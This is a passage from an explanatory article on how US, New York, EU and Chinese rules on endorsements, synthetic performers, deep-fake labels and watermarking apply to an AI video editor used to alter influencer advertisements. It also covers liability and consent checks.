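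The Guides explain how the FTC applies the general ban on deceptive advertising, but they carry no penalty of their own. A separate FTC rule on reviews and testimonials, in effect since October 2024, bars businesses from creating testimonials that misrepresent whether the person exists, whether they used the product or what they experienced. Knowing violations can bring penalties of more than $50,000 each.

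The FTC doesn't normally treat a message as an endorsement if viewers would take the presenter for the company's spokesperson, such as someone reading out the features of a bottle. Influencers are different because advertisers hire them for the trust their followers place in their opinions. The influencer could also sue the owner for false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, if the edited video would make viewers think the influencer had approved product B.

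An edited video could also mislead viewers about how well a product performs. In 1965, the US Supreme Court upheld the FTC's case against Colgate-Palmolive over a television commercial that seemed to show its shaving cream softening sandpaper. The "sandpaper" was actually a sheet of plexiglass with sand on it. Similarly, if the influencer's hair shone because of shampoo A, a video that shows the same hair with bottle B presents a result that B didn't produce.

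Owners also need to check that the edit hasn't removed the notice that the influencer was paid. If the influencer disclosed the payment aloud, a new script could easily leave out the disclosure.

### New York's law on synthetic performers

Since 9 June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose conspicuously when an advertisement includes a "synthetic performer". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset that is meant to look like a human performer but isn't recognisable as a particular real performer.

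That definition leaves out a recognisable influencer, even if Buzzy has changed their words. But if the owner uses Buzzy's character swap to replace the influencer with an invented person, the advertisement needs a disclosure. This looks backwards if the aim is to protect viewers, since a false statement from someone they trust is more likely to mislead them than an invented face. It makes more sense alongside New York's likeness law, which the act leaves untouched, because only a real person can sue under it.

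The duty applies only to a business that produces an advertisement for its own goods or services and actually knows that it contains a synthetic performer. An owner who typed the request has that knowledge. Newspapers, television networks and streaming services that only carry the advertisement are exempt, as are audio advertisements and the use of AI solely to translate a human performer's speech. The act has no separate exemption for minor edits, but removing a passer-by doesn't create a synthetic performer.

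The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. If a court counted each of Creati's ten ad versions as a separate violation, the total would be $46,000, but the act doesn't specify how to count violations. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* points out that the act doesn't expressly let private individuals sue, so enforcement would probably fall to the state's attorney general.

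The Trump administration issued an executive order aimed at pre-empting state AI rules on the same day New York enacted the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026). The law still took effect, as Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) confirmed at the end of August. New York was the first state with such a law, and ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* reported that a similar bill was pending in California.

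### Europe's two duties

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, the company that offers an AI tool under its own name (the "provider") must mark the tool's output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated or altered. A business that uses the tool, such as an advertiser (the "deployer"), must tell viewers if the result is a deep fake.

Creati would be the provider of Buzzy even though it rents other companies' models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), it can rely on a mark that ByteDance adds, but must still show that the mark meets the requirements. Being based outside the EU doesn't exempt Creati if it sells there. The shop owner can also be covered while outside the EU, for example if they post a deep fake on the open internet and expect people in the EU to see it.

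The duty to tell viewers has applied since 2 August 2026. The marking duty began on the same day for new tools, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave tools already on the market until 2 December. Buzzy launched in April, so it qualified for the later deadline, which has now passed.

The AI Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" to include invented people who could plausibly exist. Content can be a deep fake even if the advertiser didn't mean to deceive anyone.

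The shop owner's video probably meets that definition, because the influencer is real and viewers would believe the influencer had held product B and spoken the new lines. The owner's best counterargument is that the Commission treats some changes to advertisements as minor, including "compositions and arrangements of existing products". That might cover moving a bottle on a table, but the argument is much less convincing when a real person appears to recommend the bottle, and it doesn't apply to the new speech.

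Works that are evidently creative or satirical can use a less intrusive disclosure. The owner is unlikely to qualify, because the Commission excludes videos in which a realistic synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product just to show what it does.

People must be able to see or hear the label without special software, so the owner can't rely on Creati's hidden mark. A note in the terms of use isn't enough either. The label should appear at the start, and again later if viewers are likely to miss the beginning.

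Breaking either duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies and startups, the limit is whichever is lower, so a shop with a turnover of €500,000 would face a fine of at most €15,000. If Creati counts as a small company and its turnover matches the $15 million it has claimed in annual recurring revenue, its limit would be about $450,000.

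These readings are provisional because the Commission's guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

### Removing a passer-by or changing a sentence

The Commission's examples divide Creati's edits into two groups. The Commission says that removing a passer-by, adjusting the lighting or adding a new background for clearly aesthetic purposes may be too insignificant to make a video a deep fake. But its list of changes that the toolmaker must mark includes realistic speech in a specific person's voice, with no exception for a harmless rewording.

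| Edit Creati advertises | Hidden mark from Creati? | Visible label from the business? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the lighting | No, if minor | Usually not |
| Remove a passer-by | Only if it changes the meaning | Usually not |
| Add a logo | Probably not | Usually not |
| Change the background | Probably, if the scene is new | Not if the change is clearly aesthetic |
| Replace the product in someone's hand | Yes, in most cases | Probably |
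| Change a spoken line | Yes | Yes, if it sounds like the real person |

Context can move an edit up the table. Removing one stranger from behind a presenter changes nothing a buyer cares about, but removing forty people from a hotel pool makes the hotel look quieter than it is. Both are the same type of edit, so Creati can't decide from the type alone whether the result needs a mark. Marking every clip that a generative model has altered would be simpler and safer.

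An edit can also mislead people about a product without replacing it. The Commission counts an AI-generated product image as a deep fake if it could mislead people about the real product, for instance by making it look better than it does in real life. An edit that accidentally smooths a scratched bottle or changes the size printed on the label could therefore cause a legal problem.

### China's labelling rules

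China has required labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025, under measures issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies. Services that generate or significantly alter realistic video of people must put a visible notice on the opening frame and near the player, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Anyone who publishes the video must declare that it is AI-generated, and platforms must check for the hidden label.

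A service can supply a clip without the visible notice if the customer requests it, but it must explain the customer's labelling duty and keep a record for at least six months. The measures set no fines and leave penalties to existing laws.

China's older "deep synthesis" rules address consent more directly than the EU's labelling duties do. A service that lets users edit faces or voices must prompt them to inform the person being edited and get their separate consent. The rules cover services offered in mainland China, so they don't apply to Buzzy's overseas customers merely because Creati has a Chinese parent company. Such a prompt would still suit Creati's influencer example.

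| Rule | Who has the duty? | Maximum penalty | Are minor edits exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC testimonial rule | Mainly the business | Over $50,000 per knowing violation | Yes, in effect, if the testimonial stays true |
| New York and California likeness laws | The business using the person's likeness | Damages, which vary | No |
| New York synthetic performer law | The business producing its own advertisement | $1,000, then $5,000 per violation | Yes, in effect, through the definition |
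| EU hidden marking | The toolmaker | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes |
| EU deep fake label | The business using the tool | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes, if they don't affect how authentic the video seems |
| China's labelling measures | Toolmaker, publisher and platform | Set by other laws | Partly, because the visible label applies to significant changes |

### Do hidden marks survive?

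C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is the best-known standard for recording where a video came from. A program that supports it attaches a digitally signed record of how the file was made and edited. If someone later changes the picture without updating the record, checking software can detect the mismatch.

A Buzzy customer who adds captions in another editor will probably lose the record if that program doesn't support C2PA. Many social platforms also remove metadata from uploads, and a screen recording never contains the record.

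A watermark is a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself, so it can survive the loss of metadata. Good watermarks also survive ordinary compression and some cropping. They are less reliable when another generative model redraws the clip, because the model may remove the pattern as noise.

An editor that preserves the original footage well could weaken the watermark on its output. Suppose a rented model redraws a clip and watermarks the whole frame, and Buzzy then copies the original pixels back everywhere except around the bottle. Most of the watermark would disappear. Creati would have to add its own after blending instead of relying on the model supplier's.

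EU law doesn't require C2PA or any other specific marking technique. Providers may combine several, and the marks should withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks as far as technically feasible. The EU's voluntary code of practice generally calls for several layers of marking, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Providers must also give people who see the content a way to detect the marks.

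Platforms are a weak point in this system because those that only host or transmit a video have no duty under Article 50 to preserve the marks, though the Commission "strongly" encourages them to do so. A missing mark therefore proves very little about whether a video is genuine. The visible label is more dependable for an advertisement, since it stays in the picture unless someone crops or edits it out.

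### Who is liable?

The shop owner carries most of the risk. The owner chose the edit, published the advertisement and profits from it, so is the obvious target for the FTC, the influencer and, in Europe, the regulator responsible for deep fake labels. Hiring an agency can change the owner's position under the AI Act, because a company that only commissions an advertisement and has no control over the agency's use of AI isn't a deployer. The influencer could still bring a claim against the company.

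An influencer who didn't know about an edit is a victim of it, but the FTC can hold influencers liable if they approve the edited version and post it to their followers when they know, or should know, that its claims are false. An influencer who signs a broad editing clause therefore has reason to review the edited version before it is published.

Creati's clearest duty is to add the hidden mark the EU requires. The European Commission points out that a label wouldn't make an unlawful clip lawful. American law is less settled on when the maker of a general-purpose editor is responsible for what its customers create. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, can apply to toolmakers, but only if the tool's main purpose is to produce people's likenesses or voices without permission. Buzzy has many other uses, so it probably doesn't fit that description.

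An EU rule gives Creati a stronger reason to check what customers do with faces. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited providers from selling AI systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards against it. An editor that accepts real faces and changes clothes on request is the sort of tool that needs safeguards, such as the filters, usage restrictions and ways to report abuse that the regulation lists. Ordinary virtual try-on tools remain legal.

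### What Creati says and does

Zhang supports labelling. In 2025, before the New York and EU rules took effect, she said in a promotional article on VentureBeat that people would be comfortable with Creati's synthetic presenters "as long as sellers properly mark and let audiences know they are AI-generated". She made the same argument to AIM Research, which also reported that Creati enforces strict content guidelines. Neither article describes what the guidelines prohibit or how Creati enforces them.

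Zhang's remark leaves labelling to sellers, which matches the EU's rule on visible labels but not its rule on hidden marks. Creati's April release mentions neither labels nor marks. It also doesn't mention a consent check, although Creati worked directly with more than 20 influencers when it cloned voices for its own presenters. In the Buzzy example, the customer alters footage of someone who agreed to make a different advertisement.

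Filmora found that, among Buzzy's paid plans, only the $19 plan limits uploads of real faces. The limit may deter some casual misuse, but customers can avoid it by paying another $20 a month, which doesn't show that the person in the video has agreed to anything. Filmora doesn't mention any further check.

Other companies at least address consent in their terms. Pictory's *Terms of Service* require anyone who uploads material for an avatar or voice clone to guarantee that they are the person shown or have that person's clear written consent. Pika's *Acceptable use Policy*, in a version from 2024, allows users to submit images of other people only with explicit consent. Such terms mostly move the risk to the customer, since a dishonest customer can simply agree to them. They would still help an honest shop owner who hasn't realised that paying for a video doesn't by itself give them the right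 to alter it.

A better check would be for Buzzy to ask the influencer to approve the finished clip. Creati could send the influencer a link, record the answer and release the unwatermarked file once they agree. This would take minutes for a genuine collaboration and would also settle whether the influencer stands by the new words, though it wouldn't prove that they had used product B.

### Recreating other people's videos

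Buzzy's agent raises a different copyright question because it helps users recreate viral videos. Copyright protects how someone expresses an idea, so a shop can generally borrow a popular format, such as opening with a failed product test and revealing the solution. It can't safely copy the original footage, music, script and sequence of shots. Uploading someone else's video and asking Buzzy to change only the person and the product is much riskier than asking for a new video with a similar opening.

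The base models have also led to copyright disputes. After ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, Disney and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, accused the company of infringing their copyrights. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. The most immediate effect on Buzzy's customers is likely to be stricter filters, which can block legitimate requests even when the influencer has consented in writing.
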